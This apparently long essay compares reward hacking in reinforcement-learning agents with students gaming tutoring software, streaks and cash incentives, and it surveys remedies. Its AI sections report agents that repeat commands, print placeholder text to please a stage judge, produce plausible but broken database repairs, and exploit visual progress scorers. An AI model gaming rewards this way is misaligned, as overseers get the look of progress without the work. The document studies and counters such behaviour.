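The fading bonus usually helped when Qin and colleagues added it to agents that were already learning by replaying their own successful attempts. The math agent's accuracy on one set of contest problems rose from 56.9 to 60.1 percent. On simulated household tasks, a small model's success rate rose from 77.3 to 88.9 percent, but a larger model's fell from 90.6 to 85.2 percent. An agent that already uses its tools well may not need the bonus.

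Some of the extra activity may also continue without the bonus. Qin and colleagues' search agents made about 14 calls per question. They did better than an earlier search agent on all four sets of questions that required several facts, but worse on two of the three sets that required only one. The extra searches may well have helped with the harder questions, but the average number of calls doesn't show how many the agents needed.

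### Rituals for a judge

Agents can also learn to look busy when a judge checks how they work. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes an agent that misleads its judge by rerunning one test command. That example is only an illustration, but an experiment in the paper measured the same kind of behavior. The method divides a software task into stages, such as reproducing a fault, fixing it and testing the fix. The judge helps decide whether the agent has met each stage's requirements.

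In this method, a successful attempt earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. Passing a stage adds 0.5 points to each step in that stage if the attempt succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. Failing the stage subtracts the same amounts. A step in a failed attempt therefore gets at most −0.8, and a step in a successful one gets at least 0.5, unless it breaks one of the rules described below. As with the capped bonus, passing stages can't make a failure outscore a success.

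But stage rewards still count when all attempts at a task fail or when at least 75 percent succeed. Otherwise, the agent learns from the outcome alone. When every attempt fails, the only difference in reward is between −0.8 for a passed stage and −1.2 for a failed one. The training method magnifies small differences in reward, as Rahman and colleagues' did, so even this gap can have a strong effect. The agent therefore has the most to gain from impressing the judge on tasks it can't yet solve.

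To prevent this, the method adds a check that can only take points away. It penalizes a tool call or step that breaks any of six rules:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running a command that does nothing or only waits
- printing fixed text that has nothing to do with the state of the task
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any action before the end
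- running a command again in the same stage when nothing has changed

A step that breaks a rule scores −1 or lower, even in a successful attempt. Following the rules earns nothing, so the agent can't gain reward by adding steps that pass the check. Gao and colleagues' Clip rule works similarly for written solutions.

The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters for 30 updates, with and without this penalty. The model solved 44.0 percent of a standard set of software problems before training, 49.4 percent after training without the penalty, and 56.0 percent after training with it. The model trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training, while the model trained with it hardly repeated them more often at all. The model trained without the penalty also made 18.7 percent more tool calls than the other. Many of its extra actions printed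 placeholder text or read the same thing again, which filled its working memory without advancing the repair.

This is strong evidence that the stage rewards encouraged empty activity. The model still solved more problems than it had before training, but the gain was less than half as large. With the penalty in place, the stage rewards helped. The model with stage rewards and penalties kept improving, while a model trained on outcomes alone improved for about 15 updates and then fell back to roughly where it had started.

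The researchers found almost no repeated commands, but they counted them with the same rules they used for the penalty, so the count would miss any repetitive behavior those rules don't cover. Cheng and colleagues' math model got around a similar check by repeating itself in different words.

The judge was fairly accurate. Another language model checked 5,912 of its stage verdicts and found 4.84 percent of them wrong. But the judge can become less accurate as the agent learns, because if it reliably mistakes one kind of empty action for progress, training makes that action more common.

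### Extra credit for failed repairs

If an activity reward counts only when an attempt fails completely, it might seem harmless. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-RL*, tested three such rewards with agents that repair faulty database commands. Their main reward was the share of tests that the repaired command passed. If it passed none, the agent could still earn up to 0.2 points in one of these ways:

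- **Partial correctness:** 0.1 points if the command ran, and up to 0.1 for using the same tables and columns as the correct solution.
- **A judge's opinion:** up to 0.2 points from a language model that scored the attempt and the final command.
- **A checklist:** 0.1 points if the command ran, and up to 0.1 for identifying known faults in its reasoning.

All three rewards led to lower success rates than the tests alone, even though an agent that names the right fault and writes a command that runs is probably closer to a solution than one that does neither.

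| Reward in the last stage of training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 44.4% |
| Tests and partial correctness | 42.8% |
| Tests and the judge | 41.4% |
| Tests and the checklist | 42.0% |
| No last stage of training | 40.6% |

The last row shows that training on the tests alone raised success by 3.8 percentage points, while training with the judge raised it by only 0.8. The extra rewards mostly reduced the benefit of training and didn't leave the agents worse than before.

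The test set had 500 problems, so the gaps correspond to 8, 15 and 12 problems. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance. All three are in the same direction, but they aren't independent because they share the same comparison agent. The losses were small for ordinary queries and larger for problems that involved managing the database or customizing its functions. With the judge, success on management problems fell from 45.3 to 38.7 percent.

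Qu and colleagues attribute the losses to reward hacking, saying the agents learned to produce plausible commands and promising-looking repair attempts that didn't fix the fault. They measured the lower success but not how often the agents did this. Counting the failed repairs that earned high extra rewards at the beginning and end of training would test their explanation more directly.

### Looking thorough with a single search

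*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small agent that answered questions by searching an encyclopedia. The agent earned points for how closely its answer matched the correct one, and more if the words of its answer appeared in the passages it had found. It lost points for making many searches, repeating searches and writing badly formed commands. Verma added these amounts together, so the agent could gain from good habits even when its answer was wrong.

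After 500 updates, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 percent of the test questions. After 1,000 updates, its reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. Training broke down around update 1,302, when the responses grew too long. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training broke down again at update 1,416.

Verma says the agent learned to look busy by searching a lot and producing answers that seemed well supported. This doesn't seem to fully match the figures. At update 1,000, the agent made only about one search per question, and its score for using words from the passages was about 88 percent. It seems to have looked careful and economical, which is what the additional rewards and penalties favored. It was more like Tian and colleagues' timid agents than like those that kept making calls.

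Verma measured the 7-point fall in accuracy, but its true size is uncertain. The project's early tests often had only about 36 questions per set. Verma calculates that an accuracy near 50 percent on so few questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. If the fall came from a handful of such sets, chance could explain much of it.

The evidence for endless searching is weaker. Verma reports that an agent rewarded only for correct answers made many redundant searches before training collapsed, but gives no counts. An experiment that removed only the penalty for searching stopped after about 250 updates, and Verma calls its result too weak for a conclusion. Tian and colleagues' experiment supports the same advice with better data, since their agents' number of turns rose sharply when calls carried no penalty.

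Verma's advice on web forms comes from reasoning about the design. If an engineer rewards an agent each time it fills in a field, the agent may fill in fields over and over without submitting the form. Verma recommends checking the state of the form and giving a reward only if the right value is in the right field. Even then, the agent could get stuck in a loop like Fido's if it can clear a field and earn the reward again by refilling it. To prevent this, the engineer would have to reward each field only once, or take the reward back when the agent clears the field.

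Verma also recommends making some rewards for good habits depend on a correct answer, though this barely helps an agent that almost never succeeds.

An overseer can also restrict activity too much. Verma's agent did badly on questions that required several facts because it was allowed too few turns. Raising the limit to four improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. The agent could already make use of another search but hadn't had a turn left for it. An engineer should therefore check how many calls a good attempt needs before penalizing them.

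### Scoring robots from pictures

A software agent's overseer can often check its progress by running a test or looking up a value. This kind of check isn't available for a robot folding a towel. Engineers can instead train a model to estimate progress from camera images, for example from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end, and reward the robot according to these estimates.

The easiest way to label the images is by time, because nobody has to judge each image by hand. If a person takes 10 seconds to guide a robot through a task successfully, the image after 3 seconds gets a label of 0.3 and the image after 8 seconds gets 0.8. The labels make sense as long as the work advances steadily, but they also go up when the person hesitates. The same robot position can get different labels from a fast demonstrator and a slow one.

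Mistakes cause a more serious problem. Suppose the robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It grips the cup after 3 seconds, drops it after 5, picks it up again after 8 and puts it on the shelf after 10. The demonstration ends in success, so an engineer may well keep it. But the labels rise with time, so the image just before the drop gets a label just under 0.5 and the images after it get higher ones, as if dropping the cup were progress.

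Leaving out demonstrations with mistakes doesn't solve the problem. In the remaining demonstrations, the arm is near the shelf only when it is holding a cup and the task is nearly done, so the scoring model may learn to judge progress by the arm's position. If a robot later drops the cup and carries on with an empty gripper, the model may still give it a score of 0.8 when the gripper reaches the shelf. Human judges made a similar mistake when the simulated hand stopped between the camera and an object.

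If the robot receives this score as a reward at every step, it can earn 80 points by holding its empty gripper near the shelf for 100 steps. To fix its mistake, it would have to go back down for the cup, where the scores are around 0.3, so the scoring model would penalize the correction. If the robot were rewarded only for changes in the score, it would earn nothing by waiting, but it would still lose about 0.5 points by going back before it could earn them again.

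Training can make rare scoring errors common. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 percent of its early attempts, and the model that scores videos of them mistakes 5 percent of the failures for successes. These mistakes make up 4.5 percent of all attempts, so almost a third of the attempts with a high score are failures. If repeating a movement that the model mistakes for success is easier than completing the task, training will favor that movement. The model could still judge 95 percent of failures correctly in a test on ordinary videos.

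*Large Reward Models* reports that an unspecialized visual scorer lowered robots' success by 11.6 and 28.4 percentage points on two tasks but improved it on two others. The losses alone don't show that the robots learned to look busy, because an inaccurate score can also confuse a learner. If the robots were exploiting the scorer, its estimates of progress in their failed attempts should have risen during training while their real success fell.

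## Do students fall into the same trap?

Tutoring software is a good place to look for the trap in people, because it records every answer and every request for help. A typical program sets a problem, checks each step and offers a series of hints, the last of which gives the answer. The program moves on once the student enters the right answer. Its designers want students to learn the material, but students can enter right answers without learning it.

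### Right answers without learning

Some students type 1, 2, 3, 4 or tick every box until the program accepts an answer. Others click through the hints until the last one shows what to enter, a habit that Aleven and Koedinger studied in *Limitations of Student Control* (2000). In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) call both habits "gaming the system." LearnLab's *The Help Tutor* cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues in which 30 percent of students' actions were quick requests for help, one after another.

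These students hurry to the end of the lesson, while Fido puts off going into the house. But finishing a lesson is also only a sign of progress toward what the teacher wants, which is a student who can solve the next problem without help.

Gaming is tempting because it can save time. Suppose a question has four options and no penalty for wrong answers. A student who tries the options one by one needs 2.5 tries on average, which takes about five seconds, while working out the answer might take a minute. Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2007), quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, suggest that students may know how to use hints properly but prefer a right answer now to a benefit later. A low discount factor kept Fido from pacing, but for students it makes the shortcut more attractive, because the benefits of learning come late.

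Many programs try to prevent this by counting only first attempts and repeating a skill until the student has mastered it. If mastery means three right answers in a row, a student who guesses among four options needs 84 questions on average, which takes seven minutes at five seconds each. Guessing is much slower when the student has to type in a number. Even so, a patient student can advance without learning. Baker and colleagues point out that a program eventually runs out of problems and reuses old ones, and that teachers sometimes move students on so they don't fall too far behind.

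### How much do these students learn?

Baker and colleagues studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a two-lesson unit on drawing scatterplots. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a set order, while pretending to look at someone else. They saw gaming in 3 percent of these observations, but saw 24 percent of the students do it at least once.

Students who gamed more did worse on the test afterward, with a correlation of −0.38. The link remained when the researchers controlled for students' prior knowledge and overall course performance. Students spent much more time chatting about other things (11 percent of the time) than gaming, but chatting had a weaker correlation with test scores (−0.19) that could have been due to chance.

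| Students | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, low score before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two groups started level, but the students who gamed ended up 24 points behind. That group had only eight students, so the gap could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). Students were also labeled as gaming "often" if they were seen doing it more than 10 percent of the time, and each student was observed about eight times, so one sighting could be enough.

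Since gaming took up so little time, lost time can't explain much of the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on exactly the steps they find hardest, or that gaming is a sign that a student cares more about finishing than about learning. They think boredom is an unlikely cause, because students who often gamed spent no more time than others chatting, daydreaming and the like.

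Gaming seems to hurt some students' learning but not others', according to *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS*. A student who already knows the material may click through the hints to save time without losing anything.

Researchers now usually detect gaming from the program's records. People label short stretches of activity, and a computer then learns to recognize the pattern or follows rules based on it. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40 percent of students game at least sometimes, depending on the software.

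The software's design seems to matter more than the student's character. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study in which features such as abstract hints and confusing toolbars accounted for up to 56 percent of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in math. This fits the idea that students respond to what the program makes easy, though the features were not assigned at random.

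Zhang and colleagues also asked ten students to think aloud while they solved chemistry problems. They divided the records into 117 stretches of eight actions each and found gaming in 39 of them. Students spoke an average of 105 words during these stretches, compared with 74 in the others. They read out or repeated information from the program in 46 percent of the gaming stretches and 24 percent of the rest. The researchers conclude that gaming doesn't simply mean a lack of mental effort.

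I don't think the word counts show this very well. Asking for one hint after another counts as gaming, and students thinking aloud often read the hints out, so the counts may include words from the hints. Zhang and colleagues also report less planning during gaming, but the difference between about 8 of 39 stretches and 21 of 78 is too small to support the near certainty their statistics suggest.

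Gaming can mislead the overseer as well. Many programs use a student's past answers to estimate what they know, then choose the next exercise accordingly. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) added simulated gaming to the records of two real groups of students. Three common kinds of estimate tended to become less accurate, especially when the simulated gaming was random guessing. A student who guesses may therefore get unsuitable exercises, which could give them another reason to guess.

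### Practice without mastery

Some students keep practicing a skill and never learn it. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong called this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud. By their definition, a student is wheel-spinning if they have done ten problems on a skill without mastering it, and mastery usually means three right answers in a row. *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* (Wan and Beck, 2015) reports wheel-spinning in 31 percent of the combinations of student and skill in one tutoring program and 38 percent in another.

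A weak student can meet the definition without any incentive to stay stuck, even though the pattern looks a lot like Fido's pacing. Someone who gets each problem right 40 percent of the time needs 24 problems on average to get three right in a row, while someone who gets 80 percent right needs about five.

The evidence suggests that students get stuck because they lack skill. Beck and Rodrigo (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied 116 students in the Philippines who used a program about scatterplots. Among those who eventually mastered a skill, 90 percent did so within seven problems. Wheel-spinning, or practicing a skill without mastering it, was more common among students who often looked confused (a correlation of 0.48, after accounting for pretest scores) and less common among those who were absorbed in the work (−0.52). Its correlation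 with boredom was only 0.15 and could have been due to chance.

Students who spun their wheels also gamed the system more. Beck and Rodrigo used a program that searches correlations for likely causes, and the results suggested that students get stuck first and game afterward. That order is uncertain because the results depend on which variables the researchers include. If it is right, some students game because they can't do the work.

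Wan and Beck found that students with the weakest grasp of a skill's prerequisites got stuck on it about 50 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent of those with the strongest. The cause may be a more general difficulty with math rather than a lack of the right preparation, because students' results on two randomly chosen skills were about as good at predicting who would get stuck.

These students lack a skill they need, like the robot vacuum that can't climb a doorstep, so a bigger reward for mastery wouldn't help them. The program keeps them stuck by setting another problem of the same kind. Rewarding persistence could make things worse. EdSurge's *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019) warns that students who lack the basics may repeat a mistake until it becomes a habit.

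Students also repeat work they have already mastered. In the Philippine study, relatively few students were still working toward mastery by the seventh problem on a skill, and most were getting extra practice. The program set these exercises too, so the repetition alone doesn't show that anyone was collecting rewards.

### Points and streaks

Learning apps add rewards that students can collect for their own sake. The language app Duolingo gives points for lessons, ranks learners on leaderboards and counts their consecutive days of practice. If an easy lesson earns as many points as a hard one, a learner who wants points does best by repeating easy lessons.

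Some learners fall into the same trap. One learner, writing for ATD, an association for workplace trainers, describes switching from Duolingo's main Japanese lessons to easy character practice while sick, because it also maintained their streak. After recovering, they stayed with the easy exercises, and their vocabulary and grammar suffered. This is a clear case of stalling, although the learner did get better at reading Japanese script.

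For *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022), Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues collected more than 30,000 posts and comments from Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users. They describe people who became so fixated on points and rankings that they lost sight of learning the language. The reasons they found included competitiveness, compulsion and following the crowd. About 21 percent of the complaints they analyzed concerned such misuse, but this doesn't show how common it is, because they searched the forums for words such as "cheat," "misuse" and "harmful" and interviewed only people who said they had misused the rewards.

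How easily a streak becomes an empty ritual probably depends on what a learner must do to keep it. One practice problem a day is enough on the learning site Khan Academy, according to the site's *Keeping your streak alive*. Duolingo lets learners pause a streak for a day, which might spare some of them from doing an exercise just to keep it.

An experiment in Peru had more encouraging results. Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (*Streaks to Success*, 2025) randomly assigned 60,000 pupils in grades four to six to get different messages about a math app, or none, during their summer break. The app offered 30 exercises each week. One group got messages about their streaks of completed weekly assignments, another got personal reminders and praise, and a third got a general reminder.

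Only 5.3 percent of the pupils who got no messages used the app at all during the six weeks. Streak messages raised this by 2.8 percentage points and personal reminders by 3.8. Among pupils who used the app at least once, those who got streak messages came back more regularly. Aulagnon and colleagues also checked whether streak messages led pupils to give up after breaking a streak, and found no sign that they did.

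About 1,500 pupils took a test at the end. Those who had received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had received none, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 5 to 7 percent of the others. Streak messages also made pupils slightly more likely to take the test, which could have distorted the comparison, and pupils who got them didn't score clearly better than those who got reminders. Still, these results show no sign that pupils who kept up a streak learned less.

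The app's streak counted weekly sets of exercises, so pupils had to do some math to extend it. That may be why the streak did no visible harm.

Points are also easy to mistake for learning. In *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), learners praise progress bars for showing their progress, and one says that badges lead to longer sessions. Neither comment shows what they learned. *From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026) notes that the activities that earn points may overlap with the outcome the points are supposed to predict. If students get points for finishing lessons, those with many points will have finished many lessons, regardless of how much they remember. The study therefore compares early points in one set of lessons with later participation in another set that earns no points.

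### Points for days instead of questions

An overseer may do better to reward a different sign of progress than to stop rewarding signs altogether. *Counting days is a spacing incentive* (YeckehZaare and Resnick, 2025) tested this with 143 university students in an introductory programming course. Half earned points for every practice question they answered, and the others for every day they answered at least ten questions correctly.

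Giving points per day was meant to get students to spread out their practice, which helps people remember things longer. If points are given per question, a student who answers 400 questions in the last four days of the semester earns as much as one who answers ten a day for 40 days. The student who crams earns only a tenth as much as the other when points are given per day.

| | Points per question | Points per day |
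|---|---|---|
| Days of practice | 17.3 | 38.5 |
| Questions answered | 392.5 | 415.0 |
| Final exam | 81.7% | 85.3% |

The students who earned points per day did barely more work but scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the exam. The difference in exam scores was barely statistically significant, while the difference in days practiced was far too large to be due to chance. Students with low grades in earlier courses gained the most. The best students also practiced on more days but scored no higher, perhaps because they already studied well.

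The students who earned points per question showed hints of stalling. At least half of them answered between 401 and 444 questions, and nobody answered more than 444. Many may have stopped when they could no longer earn points by answering more.

YeckehZaare and Resnick also randomly assigned the two systems to 71 instructors with more than 1,600 students. Students who earned points per day practiced on 17.4 days, compared with 12.0 for those who earned points per question, but the researchers had no exam scores for either group.

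The daily points worked well because the easiest way to earn them was also a good way to study. A student who cared only about points still had to answer ten questions correctly and come back the next day.

### Marks and praise for effort

Effort is harder to reward in this way because teachers can't see it directly. They see time spent, pages filled and homework handed in, none of which requires a student to think hard. If homework earns full marks for being complete, ten careless answers earn as much as ten careful ones. Baker and colleagues foresaw the problem when they considered giving their software an "effort meter" that teachers could use for grading. They wrote that it would give students a reason for trying to learn, "or at least persuading the software you were attempting to learn."

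Researchers can also infer too much from how long students spend with a program. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) compares tutoring programs that students used for homework graded on effort. It treats more time as a sign of greater engagement because students could choose how long to stay. But they may have stayed because a longer session looked like more effort, or because the program was slower. The grading rule was the same for everyone, so it can't by itself explain why students spent longer with one program, but it makes time a poor measure of interest. The differences between the groups' scores on the standard test afterward could have been due to chance.

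Praise for effort has a better reputation, largely because of Mueller and Dweck's *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998). In one experiment, 128 fifth graders solved a set of puzzles, and the experimenter told them all that they had done well. Some also heard that they must be smart, others that they must have worked hard, and the rest heard nothing more. All the children then did badly on a much harder set. On a third set, as easy as the first, the children praised for effort solved about one puzzle more than they had at the start, while those praised for intelligence solved about one fewer.

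In another of the experiments, children reported their scores to a child they would never meet. Praise for intelligence led more of them to exaggerate than praise for effort did, about 38 percent compared with about 13 percent.

Later results were less clear. In *You Can't Change Your Basic Ability, but You Work at Things, and That's How We Get Hard Things Done* (2019), Li and Bates tested 624 children aged 10 to 12 in China and found that praise for intelligence did not harm their performance. Age may also matter. Amemiya and Wang argue in *Why Effort Praise Can Backfire in Adolescence* (2018) that teenagers may take praise for effort as a hint that they lack ability.

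We can learn little about the trap from this. The children in Mueller and Dweck's experiment heard one sentence of praise after they had actually solved the puzzles, and they had no chance to get more praise by looking busy. To test for the trap, researchers would have to praise visible effort repeatedly and then check whether the children had learned more or only become better at showing effort.

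### When a reward spoils the fun

Rewards can also make people less interested in what they were doing, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett's *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers picked 51 nursery school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing.

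One to two weeks later, the researchers watched the children in free play. Those who had drawn for the promised certificate spent 8.6 percent of their time drawing, about half as much as those who had received a surprise certificate (18.1 percent) or none (16.7 percent). The certificate itself did no harm, since the children surprised with one drew at least as much as those who got none. Lepper and colleagues argue that the children who expected it came to see drawing as something they did for a reward.

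Fido's trap makes a behavior too common while the reward continues, whereas the overjustification effect makes it less common after the reward stops. A child who no longer wants to draw isn't trying to show anyone progress. But judges also rated the pictures that children drew for the promised certificate as worse than the others. That finding is closer to Fido's trap, because the researchers had promised the certificate for drawing, regardless of quality.

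Psychologists have argued for decades about how general the effect is. In *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994), Cameron and Pierce combined 96 experiments and found no overall loss of interest. They saw harm mainly when people expected a material reward just for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan disagreed in their *Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), which covered 128 experiments. They objected that the earlier review had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people have little interest to lose. The table gives their estimates of how rewards affected what people later chose to do, in standard deviations.

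| Reward | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|
| Expected, for taking part | −0.40 |
| Expected, for completing the task | −0.36 |
| Expected, for doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

Despite their dispute, both sides found that praise tends to help, though Deci and colleagues found no clear benefit for children's free choices. Both also found that material rewards can reduce interest when people expect them merely for taking part in something they enjoy. In 2001, Cameron, Banko and Pierce added that rewards can increase interest in dull tasks, and many students find much of their schoolwork dull.

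Rewards may also change what people put their effort into. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (2014), Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford combined 40 years of research and found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while interest in the task better predicted how good their work was. These findings are mostly correlations, so they don't show that incentives lowered the quality.

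### Paying pupils to read

Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011) tested payments to students in more than 200 schools in three American cities. Schools were chosen at random to take part. In Dallas, second graders could earn $2 for each book they read. In New York, students were paid for their scores on a series of tests, up to $25 a test in fourth grade and $50 in seventh. In Chicago, ninth graders could earn up to $50 for a good grade in each main subject every five weeks, but they received half of the money only after finishing high school.

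Rewarding signs of progress does not always lead to empty repetition. In a 2010 version of the paper, which also included payments for attendance and good behavior in Washington, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs, such as reading, raised achievement, while paying for results did not. In Dallas, which paid students to read, reading comprehension rose by about 0.18 standard deviations.

The 2011 version is more cautious. The average effect on achievement was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three cities, and the only clear gain was among Dallas children who took their tests in English. Fryer adds that the experiments were too small to rule out effects that would have been worth the money. The experiments don't prove that paying for inputs is better, but they are evidence against the view that it must backfire.

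When Fryer's team asked New York pupils how they could earn more on the next test, they suggested things like reading the questions more carefully, but didn't mention studying harder, doing their homework or asking a teacher for help. They wanted the money but didn't know how to turn effort into a better score.

If a school offers a girl $50 for a better test result, and reading 20 books would raise her chance of getting it from 20 to 60 percent, the reading is worth an average of $20 to her, or $1 a book. But if she thinks reading won't help, the prize gives her no reason to read, however large it is. Paying her $2 a book gives her a reason either way. She can then benefit from the school's knowledge that reading helps, even if she doesn't know it herself. Engineers reward progress in NetHack for much the same reason.

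The Dallas program also made it hard to get paid for reading without understanding. A child had to answer at least 80 percent of the questions correctly on a short computer quiz about each book. The books had to match the child's reading level, and the school paid for no more than 20 per semester. Children earned an average of about $14 over the year, for about seven books, so few can have been racing through easy books for money.

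Paying for results can work too. In a small town in Ohio, Bettinger paid pupils in grades three to six for their scores on standardized tests. *Paying to Learn* (2012) reports a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations in math but none in reading, science or social studies. So pupils sometimes know how to improve a result, or work out how when they are paid for it.

*Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2012) describes a later experiment in Houston that comes closer to the trap. Fifth graders earned $2 for each math objective they mastered, as measured by a short computer test, and their parents and teachers could earn money too. The children in these schools mastered over one standard deviation more objectives than children elsewhere, a very large effect. But their scores on the state math test rose by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and their reading scores fell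 by about as much.

The children did learn some math, so progress on the objectives reflected some real learning. But their performance on the objectives improved more than ten times as much as their math did. The loss in reading suggests that some of the effort came at the expense of that subject, which nobody was paying for. Parents and teachers were also paid, so it is impossible to say how much of this the children's own rewards caused.

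### Are students like Fido?

Fido has no reason to go into the house except the rewards his owner gives him. Students usually have aims of their own, such as speaking Japanese or getting into college, and these can protect them from the trap. The learner who wrote for ATD noticed that the streak was getting in the way and was bothered by it. But students also have aims unrelated to learning. A student who games a tutoring program may only want to finish early. Repeating an action for endless points would have little appeal for that student.

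Students can also work out what a teacher means, as the action-signaling learners did in the garden. If the girl in Dallas concludes from the $2 that reading is good for her, she may keep reading when the money stops. But the daily points in the programming course probably worked mainly as a reward, even for adults who could have understood them as advice. YeckehZaare and Resnick cite several studies in which telling students about the benefits of spreading out their practice wasn't enough to change what they did.

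The third difference is that students answer to many overseers. A boy who clicks through hints in class may also face an exam, a parent who asks questions and friends who think he is wasting his time. This makes it harder for him to rely on one reward for long. In Baker and colleagues' study, the students who gamed more also talked more with the teacher or classmates about the material, though they may have been asking them for answers too. But overseers can also reward conflicting behavior, as the drop in reading scores in Houston suggests.

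To show that students are producing a sign of learning for its own sake, a study has to find that the sign improves much more than the learning. The Houston experiment meets this test best, because schools were assigned at random and the researchers measured both. The evidence on gaming is the next strongest. Students in those records got right answers without working them out, but no experiment described here changed only the reward to see whether the gaming stopped. The felt-tip pen and Peruvian studies mostly show a loss of motivation, not students pretending to learn. In Peru, the pupils were on summer vacation, and about 95 percent of those who got no messages never opened the app.

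## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Dallas could pay children to read because it quizzed them on each book and limited the number of books, which made the money hard to collect without reading. Engineers put similar conditions on progress rewards. Some limit a single reward by capping it, adding a check that can only subtract points, or scoring a solution by its weakest step. Others change the learner so that it treats rewards as information. More general designs set conditions for when any sign of progress counts.

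| Remedy | Does looping pay? | Does padding pay? | Does stalling pay? | What must the overseer measure? | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | No | No, but it may cost nothing | No | Whether the task is done | No signal before the first success |
| Changes in progress, all taken back at the end | No | No, but it may cost nothing | No | Progress at every step | Fast if the learner evaluates single steps |
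| Changes in progress, final progress kept | No | No, but it may cost nothing | A little, but less than success | Progress at every step | Fast even when every attempt fails |
| Part rewards for successes only | Only on the way to a success | Yes, if parts can repeat | No | The parts and the outcome | No signal before the first success |
| Part scores for failures only | No, if each part counts once | No, if each part counts once | Only compared with worse failures | The parts and the outcome | Fast even when every attempt fails |
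| Progress reward that fades | Until it has faded enough | Until it has faded enough | Until it has faded enough | Progress, and when to stop | Fast at first |
| Repair from comparisons | Less after each good correction | Less after each good correction | Less after each good correction | Which of two attempts is better | Needs comparisons and repeated training |

### Waiting for the first success

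If Fido gets a prize only when he is in the house, he has no reason to pace on the path. Rewarding the outcome avoids all three traps as long as the check on the outcome is sound. Its weakness is that a learner who never succeeds gets no feedback.

Training for language-model agents usually compares several attempts at the same task and favors the better ones, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, work out how often this happens. If an agent succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, all of them fail with probability

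(1 − p)ᴳ

Eight attempts will all fail 66 percent of the time for an agent that succeeds one time in 20, and 92 percent of the time for one that succeeds one time in 100. With sixteen attempts, the first agent still fails every one 44 percent of the time. Even when one attempt succeeds, a near miss earns the same outcome reward as an attempt that achieved nothing.

One task is to build a clean database from six months of messy shop records. An untrained model and a trained one each made eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the task. All 192 attempts failed, including one that built a complete database but never submitted it, so the agents would have learned nothing from a reward based only on the outcome.

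Outcome rewards don't discourage useless steps either. In *SHAPE*'s math tests, an unusual number of answers from outcome-trained models ran up to the limit of about 32,000 tokens on hard problems. The researchers think these models were repeating themselves because they couldn't find a solution. Repetition earned no reward, so this looks more like a lack of skill than a response to the reward.

### Paying for changes in progress

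*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to carry out requests in phone apps. Suppose a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 6:00 and the gym and work alarms switched off. A computer can check these three conditions, but usually does so only at the end. ProCredit runs the checks after every turn and gives the agent a reward equal to half the change in the share that pass.

Moving the wake-up alarm therefore earns 0.167 points, and moving it back loses them. Reading the list of alarms earns nothing. An agent that gets everything right receives another point, for a total of 1.5, while one that forgets the work alarm gets 0.33.

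ProCredit also gives each turn its own credit, based on what the agent earns from that turn onward:

outcome reward + 0.5 × (final progress − progress before this turn)

When the agent forgets the work alarm, the turn where it moves the wake-up alarm gets a value of 0.33, and the turn where it wrongly declares the job finished gets 0. Training compares each value with the average for all turns on the same task and adds the result to the comparison between whole attempts.

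The table shows the percentage of ordinary test tasks that models of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, standard method | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome only, best of four methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Final progress added to the total, no credit by turn | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
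| ProCredit with a discount factor of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

ProCredit clearly helps the smallest model, but with the largest it barely outperforms the best rival method. Ma and colleagues explain that larger models fail less often, which leaves less room for a progress reward to help. ProCredit also speeds up learning. After six hours of training, the smallest models completed 70.4 percent of a separate set of tasks with ProCredit and 62.0 percent with outcome rewards alone.

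Adding final progress to the total gave every attempt the same score as ProCredit did, but made little consistent difference. ProCredit's gain seems to come from crediting progress to the turn that produced it.

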